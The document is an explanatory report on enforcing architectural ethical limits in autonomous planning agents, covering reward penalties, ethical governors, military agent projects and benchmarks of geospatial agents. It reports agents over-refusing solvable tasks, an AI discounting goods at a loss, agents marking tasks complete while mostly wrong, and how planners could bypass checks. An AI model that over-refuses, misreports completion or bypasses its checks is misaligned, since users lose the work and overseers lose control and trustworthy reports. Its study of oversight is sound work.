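# Autonomous AI planning agents under light human oversight: can ethical limits built into their architecture be enforced?

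## What is a planning agent, and what does it mean to build limits into its architecture?

A planning agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans a sequence of actions, carries them out and revises the plan as results come in. Businesses already use such agents to write software and handle routine transactions. Some military and civil bodies want them for harder work, such as disaster response or monitoring disputed waters, where events move faster than people can supervise. The worry is that an agent acting at that speed will do something it must never do before anyone can stop it. A common proposal is to build ethical limits into the system's architecture, so that a forbidden action cannot reach the components that would carry it out, whatever the software has planned.

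### From goal to action and back

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that independently take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. They contrast agents with AI used as a tool, which produces an output on request and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. In their opening example, the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine for a month, and the business lost money. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The fault lay in Claude's conduct over the month rather than in any single output, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Conduct over a month is harder to supervise than a single answer.

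*A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle in detail. Its agent moves personal data between a company's servers, some inside the European Union and some outside. The agent starts with beliefs about the servers, about each action's preconditions, effects and cost, and about how large tasks break down into smaller ones. The planner searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that would complete a given task. A separate module, the action executor, attempts the next action in the sequence and reports the result. The planner then updates its beliefs, drops any alternative plans that have become impossible and adds new ones that have become possible. If an action fails, the planner discards every plan that begins with it. The executor also reports changes that no action caused, such as a server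 becoming busy or less secure, which can also trigger replanning.

The agent observes, updates its beliefs, plans, acts and plans again, so an hour later it may be carrying out a different plan from the one its supervisor read at the start.

A system can run most of this cycle but only recommend an action, leaving a person to carry it out. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". (A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.) If a tired officer does nothing, a recommended action doesn't happen, but one that an agent has already started goes ahead.

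### In, on and out of the loop

A person is usually said to be *in the loop* if they approve each action before it happens, *on the loop* if they watch the system act by itself and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if they do neither.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and an operator-supervised one is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to "in", "out of" and "on" the loop respectively. The match is loose, since some "fire and forget" guided missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though nobody approves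 what the missile does after launch.

An operator's position, in the loop or on it, depends on how the machine is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can fly an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. A commander could presumably switch between the two by changing the procedure, without altering the drone.

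A human on the loop can intervene only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the agent runs with the human out of the loop until contact returns, whatever its official classification. Such failures are to be expected, since lost communications are one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy in these systems.

### Two cases

Two invented cases will make the rest easier to follow.

In the flood case, a river has burst its banks overnight and cut a town off from its regional emergency centre. A planning agent uses short-range radio to direct several drones, which look for people, and a dozen uncrewed rescue boats, which collect them. Contact with the emergency centre returns for only a few minutes at a time, so a human is occasionally on the loop but mostly out of it. The agent's two limits are that no boat may carry more than its rated load or abandon a person it has reached in order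 to fetch a larger group.

In the strait case, a navy uses an agent to watch a contested shipping lane. The agent combines radar, ships' transponder signals and drone video. It can redirect sensors, including by sending an unarmed drone for a closer look, and raise the alert level at nearby bases, but it may not use force. A watch officer sees what the agent does and can reverse it, so the human is on the loop, at least when the shipping lane is quiet.

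On a plain reading, the Pentagon's directive covers neither agent, even if a military runs both, because the U.S. Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The exclusion is less clear for the strait agent, because its alerts could inform decisions about weapons, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans and executes multi-step military actions falls under the existing categories. Those categories may change, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued in June, announced an order for an updated directive. Just Security gives the Pentagon's deadline as 90 days.

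### Where a limit can sit

Take the rule about rated loads. An engineer could put it in any of four places.

The planner's training is one. During training, developers reward the planner for good results and penalise it for overloading a boat. Suppose the planner earns 10 points for each person delivered to safety and loses 50 for an overloaded trip. A boat rated for eight reaches a roof with fifteen people on it, and the planner's model predicts that the roof will collapse before a second trip. Taking all fifteen earns 70 points more than taking eight, and the penalty removes only 50. The planner overloads the boat. (Some readers will think it should. But then they disagree with the limit, and the question here is whether the limit holds.)

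In symbols, let *R* be the reward a plan earns, *V* the number of violations in it and *λ* the penalty for each. The planner looks for the plan with the highest value of

*R* − *λV*

and a plan with one violation beats a clean plan whenever it earns more than *λ* extra. A bigger penalty would settle the case of the roof, and designers who know the largest gain that a violation could ever bring can set the penalty above it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed framework for governing AI agents, argues that finite penalties do not *in general* substitute for hard constraints. Training adds a further difficulty, because what the planner takes into the flood is a learned tendency, and the tendency may match the intended penalty only roughly.

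The operator can also put the rule in written instructions, telling the planner never to overload a boat. The planner then takes the instruction into account along with everything else it has read. This takes almost no effort and often helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner will obey, because the instruction is only one more input to the process it is supposed to restrain.

A third option is to change the planning problem. Engineers can delete a forbidden action from the list the planner chooses from, or allow only plans that meet a condition. The planner then looks for the highest *R* among plans for which *V* = 0. An overloaded trip is no longer a candidate, however many people are on the roof. In the strait case, the simplest version is an agent with no command for firing anything. Two members of Hayashi's team had earlier built planners that worked broadly in this way, with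 the legal and ethical rules stored in the planning agent's own database.

The rule can also sit outside the planner, in a separate component that can refuse an action. Roboticists call such a component an ethical governor when it sits between the planner and the actuators, the parts that move or switch things. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built one for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre. Their enforcer monitors the robot as it runs, compares its behaviour with a formal model of the ethical rules and corrects deviations. It is independent of the logic that adapts the robot to its surroundings, so engineers can change that logic without changing the enforcer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to business software.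 The agent submits each proposed action at a checkpoint, one component checks it against policy, and four layers enforce the decision.

### What makes a limit architectural

An architecture-level limit is a restriction enforced by the connections between a system's components, rather than by what the planner has learned or been told to prefer. Training and instructions don't qualify because they are meant to influence how the planner generates plans, so the limit holds only to the extent that the planner gives it weight. Restricting the planning problem or adding a separate component that can refuse plans does qualify, because neither method depends on how highly the planner scores a forbidden plan.

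The main claim made for architecture-level limits is that they hold whatever the planner prefers. This is attractive because people would have to trust less of the system. They would not need to show that the flood agent "cares" about overloaded boats, only that an overloaded boat cannot receive the order to leave. If a separate component enforces the limits, the planner can even be a system whose workings nobody fully understands, such as a language model.

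Besanson traces the idea of a separate component to the reference monitor in computer security, a small, tamperproof program that the system must invoke whenever anything requests access to a protected resource. If the planner can skip the monitor, its limits are only advisory, and if somebody can quietly rewrite it, it protects only as much as its last editor intended.

By this standard, some systems with ethical components do not have ethical limits in the full sense. The data-transfer agent of Hayashi and colleagues, for example, has two checkers (modules separate from the planner that test its plans against rules). The legal checker rejects a plan if any action in it is illegal. The ethical checker only ranks the plans that reach it and returns the best, so if every plan is bad it returns the least bad. Both checkers run when the planner calls them, and the executor receives its instructions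 from the planner. In that layout, a faulty planner could skip the checks and still send an action to the executor. This is not a defect in the paper, which is concerned with making the checks efficient, but it shows that the label "ethical checker" on a diagram says little about enforcement unless one also knows what the component can reject and whether anything can bypass it.

Some evidence suggests that a gate in the right place works as intended, within narrow bounds. Besanson ran a simulated purchasing task with 50 different random seeds and compared a gated agent with alternatives such as auditing after the fact and filtering the agent's output. When the rules identified violations exactly, the gated agent never violated a hard constraint. This result is nearly true by construction, since a gate with a perfect rule blocks every violation that reaches it. The more informative runs made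 the rules unreliable or let the enforcement fail some of the time. Their results fit Besanson's claim that the remaining violations depend on errors in the enforcement machinery rather than on how many chances the environment offers to break a rule. Besanson says the framework is "not a safety guarantee", because a rule that misses a class of harmful actions will let them through.

### Four objections

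A *specification* is the precise statement of what a system must and must not do. De Sanctis and colleagues write theirs as rules with exceptions. In their pattern, the second flood limit would look something like this: IF a boat has reached a person THEN take the person aboard, UNLESS the boat is at its rated load IN WHICH CASE wait and call another boat. Even this example doesn't cover the case where no other boat is free. The specification objection is that nobody can write ethical limits that are precise enough for a machine to apply and also cover every case that matters.

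*Verification* means showing, by proof or testing, that a system meets its specification. The U.S. Department of Defense requires verification and trials under realistic conditions for the weapons its directive covers. The verification objection is that no available proof or set of tests covers everything a planning agent might do, so nobody can know the limits hold.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was built and tested for and those in which it is used. In the flood case, a load sensor that engineers calibrated in a clean harbour might give false readings on a hull full of mud. The objection from distribution shift is that limits that hold in foreseen conditions can fail in unforeseen ones, which are most likely in emergencies and confrontations.

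The last objection, the removal objection, is that whoever operates the system can loosen or remove the limits, whatever the architecture. This would be true even if the engineering were perfect. The Pentagon's directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms against "unauthorized parties", but the navy that runs the strait agent is an authorised party.

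## Who proposes planning agents for crises and strategic monitoring, and how far can they be trusted today?

Planning agents for monitoring disputed waters and responding to floods are still mostly proposals. The American military and its suppliers have made the most ambitious ones, while disaster-response researchers are building more modest agents that map floods and damage. Advocates give three main reasons for autonomy: events move too fast for people, there is more data than people can read, and communications fail. The systems they have announced so far mostly read and sort information and produce drafts, leaving the decision to a person.

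### Speed

Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, then fellows at Harvard, made an early case for planning agents in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024). They want the Pentagon to try agents in joint operational planning, the process by which American commands turn an objective into orders. An agent would take in more factors than a human staff can and help draft *courses of action*, the military's term for alternative plans. Once a commander had picked one, the agent would help write the resulting orders. Farnell and Coffey expect this to save hundreds of hours of staff work in each planning cycle. They also argue that better weapons won't save a force whose enemy has faster and better information. They offer no measurements and mainly ask for experiments.

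Five months later, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a project of this kind, called Thunderforge (DefenseScoop, 2025). Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models, and the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to get it first. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), the aim was to speed up large-scale planning and help planners manage masses of data. Scale AI promised that the agents would work "always under human oversight". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that by June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use work from the project in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy.

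There is little public evidence of how well Thunderforge works. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news aggregator item, relays a claim that planning teams in independent tests finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results at least as good. But the item identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization", and then describes an eBook by Scale AI, the contractor. Until someone publishes the study, these results are best read as a vendor's claim.

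In an Air Force experiment called DASH-2, human staff and AI tools had to plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2025), that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. However, not all of the AI plans would have worked, and the errors were subtle. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives Claude's example, a failure to choose the right sensor for the weather, which an officer checking plans in a hurry could easily miss.

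TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out that the official publicity was more favorable than the general's account. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reported that the machines generated "30 times more options" than human teams. The general's figures of ten options against three give a ratio of only about three to one, so the two accounts presumably count different things.

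DASH-3 went better. According to Nellis Air Force Base, AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that his team saw no hallucinations (confident inventions), which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with the subtle errors of earlier tests. The Air Force reported these initial results about its own experiment, and they compare the best tool with typical people, when a comparison with the best planners would have been fairer. Still, if the human figure is anywhere near right, even an imperfect machine could improve on it.

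Drafting is only one step of the work. Suppose a staff spends 16 minutes of each hour drafting plans, and the rest gathering information, arguing and issuing orders. Software that drafts hundreds of times faster than a person can save at most about 27% of the hour. To save more, the commander has to hand over other steps, and approval is an obvious one to cut. A fast planner therefore makes the human look like the bottleneck and strengthens the case for removing them, even though the DASH results cover only recommendations, not agents that act without approval.

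In *Loyal Servant or Loose Cannon?*, a set of slides on civil and military crisis management, Bakken, Lund-Kordahl and Eide similarly hypothesise that decision-makers will prefer supervised AI when time pressure is low and autonomous AI when it is high. They outline an experiment to test this but report no results.

### More data than people can read

Agent Network, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched in June 2026, is the clearest expression of the volume argument. According to the department's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with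 three regional commands, and the main contractors are the data company Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the first uses as military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". On that description it isn't quite a planning agent, because it stops before carrying anything out. But the assurance covers less than it seems to. If software goes through 4,000 objects and offers a commander three of them, it has ruled out 3,997 before the commander makes the final choice.

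The release contains no performance figures, but the department promises "rigorous testing" during development and fielding. Many other Pentagon offices are also starting to deploy agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the programme says that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If the official is right, architecture-level limits face a practical problem before any technical one, because nobody can enforce them on an agent they have lost track of.

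Defense One also cites Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP, who argues from complexity theory that language models will inevitably hallucinate on some tasks. A model performs a bounded number of operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so it can't reliably carry out a task that needs more operations than its tokens allow. This seems right for a model working alone, but an agent can pass a hard calculation to ordinary software. The argument therefore supports the need for outside checks more strongly than the claim that agents can't do the work.

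Having more data than people can read justifies letting agents read it, but does little to justify letting them act on it. Nobody can watch every radar track in the strait, but once an agent has summarized a night of tracks on one page, a person can read the page and decide what to do. If there is no time to read it, the argument for letting the agent act is once again about speed.

### When the link fails

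The third reason is lost communications. More staff or better screens could ease the other two problems, but a supervisor can't help an agent they can't reach. Bakken and colleagues define autonomy to include pursuing mission goals for long periods with little or no communication and compensating for failures without outside help. They also warn that nobody will be able to test such systems fully against unforeseen threats.

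The military projects above do little to meet this need. Agent Network scans the department's systems, so it depends on the connections an enemy would try to cut. Farnell and Coffey concede that there is still much to learn about how agents would perform when an enemy contests communications.

A Scale AI design comes closer and is very nearly the strait agent. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe alerting agents that run "on the edge", meaning on hardware near the sensors. When a crude sensor picks up something odd, the system immediately sends a better one to investigate. They present this as a way to pick out threats in noisy data, though software near the sensors could presumably also keep working without headquarters. The company is still developing the design, and they give no results for it. They also want people to move from "in the loop" to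 "on the loop". That is compatible with the company's earlier promise of constant human oversight, since a person who only watches is still overseeing.

The flood agent would have to keep working through a long break in contact, restrained only by its built-in limits. None of these announcements reports an agent doing this.

### Plans to go further

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, dated April 2026, foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a fuller version of Bloomberg's report, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. In it, the drafters argue that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for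 decisions made with AI, but the doctrine doesn't include those guidelines.

Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Some targeting experts hope for a more modest use of AI, for example to check target data against public maps automatically and flag anomalies for a person to review.

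The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has less to do with planning agents than its name suggests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star command that would spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). He was referring to procurement, so his argument supports buying drones faster but not letting software make decisions faster. Hegseth also wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, which would be late to discover that an ethical limit doesn't hold.

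The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. The command's mission in the memo is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, with no mention of software that plans.

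### Five levels, with ethical constraints at the fourth

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano propose a scheme with five levels for deciding what people must do as autonomy rises. Both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University but write in their own names.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | What must keep human judgement engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
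| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decide directly | Active interpretation and validation of outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Keep primary authority, with structured reliance on the AI | Critical questioning of its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out constrained tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversee and intervene | Structured intervention points and enforced reviews |
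| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and carries out actions within a defined set of missions | Design and authorise beforehand | Embedded ethical constraints and an accountability architecture |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself across complex environments | Keep strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Institutional control, validation before deployment, doctrinal limits |

The strait agent belongs at level 3 and the flood agent, while it is out of contact, at level 4. Up to level 3, people provide the safeguards while the system runs. At level 4 nobody is there to do this, so ethical constraints inside the machine have to take over. Annett and Giordano think risk rises when human engagement weakens, not because of autonomy alone. This can begin as early as level 2, because the machine has narrowed the options before anyone reviews them. They assert that early intelligence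 systems have already demonstrated this, but they cite no study.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a model called SYNTHComm, short for synthesized command and control, which varies an agent's freedom with its task. An agent sorting intelligence can have more latitude, while designating or engaging a target needs immediate human approval. System architects encode the basic logic, commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors can override or halt the system as it runs. The system's decisions and its operators' inputs go into an archive that auditors can inspect. The 2026 version adds mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold. Annett and Giordano accept that human judgement causes delay, but argue that the delay is worthwhile because only people can assess proportionality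 or collateral risk.

That reply works for the strait agent, whose watch officer can usually take another minute, but not for the flood agent, which has nobody to wait for. SYNTHComm therefore depends most on embedded constraints when its other mechanisms are unavailable, yet Annett and Giordano say least about these constraints. They want ethical boundaries in the system's structure and logic "by design", but they also describe them as encoded priorities and "weighted assessments". An engineer who took the second description literally would build another penalty, like the one for overloading a boat, rather than a limit in the architecture.

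### Twelve benchmarks of agents that read satellite images

Civil researchers have published better evidence than the military. They build agents that answer questions about satellite and aerial images, such as how many buildings stand inside a flooded area, by choosing mapping tools and running them in sequence. The flood agent would need these answers to decide where to send its boats. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the results of twelve benchmark studies of such agents and concludes that current evidence justifies only assistive roles.

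They took results from the published tables without rerunning the experiments, and compared them only within each study because tasks and scoring differ too much to pool. The twelve studies date from 2024 to 2026, and all but one had passed peer review. The selection is not exhaustive, and three of the studies reuse task sets from others, so the twelve are not fully independent evidence. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and later models may well score higher.

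Angelidis and colleagues first examined what the twelve benchmarks measure. Only one repeats its runs, so the other eleven don't measure whether an agent would give the same answer twice. Only three include questions that can't be answered from the data. None measures calibration, which is whether an agent that claims to be 90% sure is right 90% of the time. Better models won't fix these gaps in the tests.

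The DORA benchmark has 515 tasks based on 45 disasters, each with an expert trajectory, meaning the correct sequence of tool calls. Even the expert trajectories give the right answer only 80.5% of the time, because the image-reading tools make mistakes. On tasks that need two or three calls, the best of five agents was 7 percentage points behind the expert trajectories. The gap was 22 points at four or five calls, 19 at six or seven, 34 at eight to ten, and 56 at eleven or more.

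Simple arithmetic predicts a decline of roughly this kind. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *n* steps right with probability

*pⁿ*

At *p* = 0.95, the formula gives 86% for three steps and 57% for eleven. It is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and DORA's gap narrows slightly in the middle. The 7-to-56 range also comes from this one benchmark. On GeoLLM-Engine, another of the twelve, success also falls, from 100% with one tool to between 32% and 70% with ten.

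DORA tested whether poor planning explained the agents' errors by giving three agents the correct order of tools in advance. The agents then matched the expert sequence 26 to 29 percentage points more often, but their final answers improved by only 1 to 4 points. Much of the problem was in the inputs the agents gave the tools. The most common error, at 38.5%, was connecting a tool to the wrong earlier result, as would happen if an agent counted the buildings inside yesterday's flood outline instead of today's.

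A checker that enforces ethical limits by looking for forbidden steps would not flag such a plan. The plan uses the right tools in the right order and keeps the boat's load legal, but it sends the boat to the wrong street.

Agents can also complete a task incorrectly. On the Geo-OLM benchmark, one agent framework completed 79.7% of its tasks, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. Some of that difference may be harmless, because an agent can reach a right answer by an unexpected route. But in a case study on an earthquake in Turkey, all the agents running on two GPT-4o models completed every task, while their correctness ranged from 58% to 96%. A supervisor who saw only "task complete" couldn't have told which agents were more accurate.

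### Knowing when to decline

In an emergency, an agent should sometimes refuse to answer, for example when cloud covers the town or no satellite has passed over since the river rose. The GeoBenchX benchmark tests whether agents can recognize unsolvable tasks, which make up 79 of its 202. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but worst at rejecting the unsolvable ones, of which it rejected 17%. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90%, partly because it refused often, and it also rejected about 23% of the solvable tasks.

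On the three benchmarks that include unanswerable questions, Angelidis and colleagues calculated rank correlations between accuracy and correct refusal of −0.25, 0.33 and 0.50. (A value of 1 would mean that more accurate models are always better at refusing, and 0 that there is no relation.) None is statistically significant, and they conclude that capability doesn't predict abstention. That conclusion is a little too strong, because even with eleven models, the most in any of the three, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate link. The figures do show, as Claude Sonnet 4's result would on its own, that a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop when it should.

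Letting agents retry doesn't make their answers much more reliable either. On the UnivEARTH benchmark, two rounds of self-correction raised the share of questions Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered correctly from 40.0% to 64.5%, but the share it answered wrongly also rose, from 15.7% to 26.0%. Of the answers it gave, 72% were right before self-correction and 71% after.

### Earning autonomy a rung at a time

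Angelidis and colleagues propose that an agent should get more autonomy only after showing that it is reliable, that it admits what it can't know, and that others can check its work. They measure reliability by the chance that *k* separate runs of a task all succeed. If an agent got *c* out of *n* runs right, the estimate is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is far stricter than average accuracy. An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten sounds fairly dependable, but its estimated chance of five successes in a row is 56/252, or 22%.

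Their autonomy scale has five levels, each named for the human user's role. The level numbers don't match Annett and Giordano's. At level 4 of this scale a person still approves every product, whereas at Annett and Giordano's level 4 the machine selects and acts by itself.

| Rung and user's role | What the agent does | What it must show | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Finds images, answers simple look-ups | That it reports when no suitable image exists | Partly |
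| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a product, such as a flood map, for an analyst to edit | Accuracy, with a map of the uncertainty | Partly |
| 3. Consultant | Runs a multi-step task with checkpoints | Repeated success on past disasters, useful refusals | Only for short tasks |
| 4. Approver | Makes a finished product for a person to approve | Agreement with analysts during live events, evidence that others can rerun | No |
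| 5. Observer | Acts without approval | Stable performance under continuous monitoring | Only for minor jobs, such as screening out cloudy images |

Agent Network, as the Department of War describes it, would sit around rung 2 of this ladder. The AI in the targeting doctrine, which initiates actions while people watch, would sit on rung 5. Angelidis and colleagues didn't study military systems, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to them. But the Pentagon has published nothing comparable to support a higher rung for its own agents.

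Before acting alone, an agent would go through a staged readiness protocol, though none has formally passed even the first stage. In that stage, developers would improve the benchmarks by running each task five times, adding unanswerable versions and asking the agent how confident it is in every answer. The agent would then attempt jobs from past disasters, which poses no risk to anyone. Emergency services can supply these from their archives, which hold the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. Next, the agent would work on live events without any of its output being released, and after that its work would go through the service's normal quality control. Only then could it act alone, on jobs where errors do little harm and are easy to spot, and it would lose that autonomy at any sign of drift. Each emergency service would set its own pass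 marks.

Replay works better for agents that make maps than for the flood agent, because the archive holds a map to compare with the agent's. If the flood agent sends a boat down a street where no boat went during the actual flood, nobody can tell from the records whether it would have saved anyone. Somebody would have to build a simulation, and then check again whether the simulation resembles the flood.

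Angelidis and colleagues answer several objections. To the claim that trust will follow as accuracy rises, they reply with GeoBenchX, where the most accurate model was the worst at refusing. This shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee trust, though trust may still follow. Another objection is that an agent that keeps declining requests is less useful. They would let each service choose its own balance, arguing that a declined request delays work by minutes while a confident wrong map can get people killed. This argument is less convincing where a delay of minutes can also be fatal, as on a collapsing roof. A third objection is that emergency services already have quality control. They reply that agents should go through it, and that it works only if the agent supplies evidence the inspectors can check.

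They also address the objection that a human is in the loop anyway. They reply that a person can check only what the system shows them, and that approving the output of a long chain of tools without seeing the evidence or the uncertainty is rubber-stamping. The strait agent's watch officer has the same problem if an alert arrives with no record of the sensor readings behind it. The officer has the authority to reverse the alert but can't tell whether to.

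## How can a separate component block a forbidden action?

If nobody can check an action in time, a component between the planner and the motors can check it instead. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the best-known one, for armed robots. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built one that simulates the available actions before the robot picks one, and control engineers use stricter versions that come with a proof. All of these can stop a forbidden action, and they differ mainly in what the machine does next.

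### Arkin's ethical governor

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's control software and its actuators. Arkin took the word "governor" from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe bounds. He proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, as Communications of the ACM reported.

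The control software proposes a response, such as firing a missile at a group of soldiers. A separate component, the governor, checks whether the response belongs to the set of ethically permissible lethal responses. If it does, the governor passes it on. If it doesn't, the governor either stops the robot from firing or substitutes a permissible response. It then reports the broken rule to the operator and to the planner, which can replan.

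Nobody could list every permissible response in advance, so the governor works out from rules whether a given one qualifies. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may or must shoot. Obligations to use force come only from the rules of engagement. Each rule has a plain-language description, a marker that switches it on or off for the mission, and a logical form. The prohibition on attacking cultural sites looks like this:

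TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

("Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence.) Whenever the control software proposes to fire, one module turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into true-or-false statements of this kind, and another compares them with the active rules. The robot may fire only if

*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *P*

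*D* means the robot has discriminated the target, each *F* means a particular prohibition applies, each *O* means a particular obligation applies, and *P* means the attack can be made proportionate. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not".

The system may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the shot. By default, then, it does not fire, even at a lawful target. How cautious this default is in practice depends on the commander's orders. One of Arkin's test missions included a standing obligation to engage enemy convoys, and under such an order every enemy convoy meets the obligation requirement.

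Unlike the other conditions, the last one, *P*, works as a sliding scale. The governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. It then compares that harm with the military importance of the target. In the prototype, importance ran from 1, which justified no collateral damage, to 5, which justified even a high level of it. The values were only placeholders, and defining proportionality is itself a hard problem. But under this design, an important enough target can justify almost any amount of harm that the prohibitions still allow.

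Human operators can overrule the governor, either to stop the robot from firing or to make it fire when the governor would block it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion component, the responsibility advisor, that has people accept responsibility before a mission starts. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that it also includes a "don't shoot" button and an override for when the robot refuses to fire. The advisor explains the refusal, two people must sign off on using the weapon, and military lawyers receive a message so they can review the decision afterwards.

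There is a reasonable case for letting people overrule a refusal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* warns that an enemy could disguise artillery as civilian buildings to trick a weapon into refusing a lawful order. Public opinion may lean the other way. Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) reports that 59% of participants in a survey from his project's first year thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was an American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s with a positive attitude to robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what other people think. The override lets operators bypass the governor's limits, which the robot cannot do on its own.

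### The funeral and the taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone in a program called MissionLab. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, based loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside a designated kill zone, and the control software issues a command to attack. The governor matches the cemetery to the rule on cultural landmarks, blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander.

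In another scenario, an enemy convoy stops near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects every release position from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It then finds and permits one that spares both buildings, although the blast could kill the people in the taxi.

These tests show that the logic works as written. The governor can block or alter an attack proposed by the control software. But the tests provide almost no evidence of whether a real drone would get the facts right. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target discrimination and concede that in most situations it was beyond the state of the art. *D* is the first condition in the formula, and every other condition depends on similar judgements. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this as the crucial question for the whole design, because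 a robot that mistakes a civilian for a soldier will apply the rules for soldiers to that civilian.

The funeral scenario has a subtler weakness, which is that the mourners were safe because of where they stood. If the funeral had been in an open field, the rule about cultural landmarks would not have applied, and the governor would have needed another rule to stop the attack.

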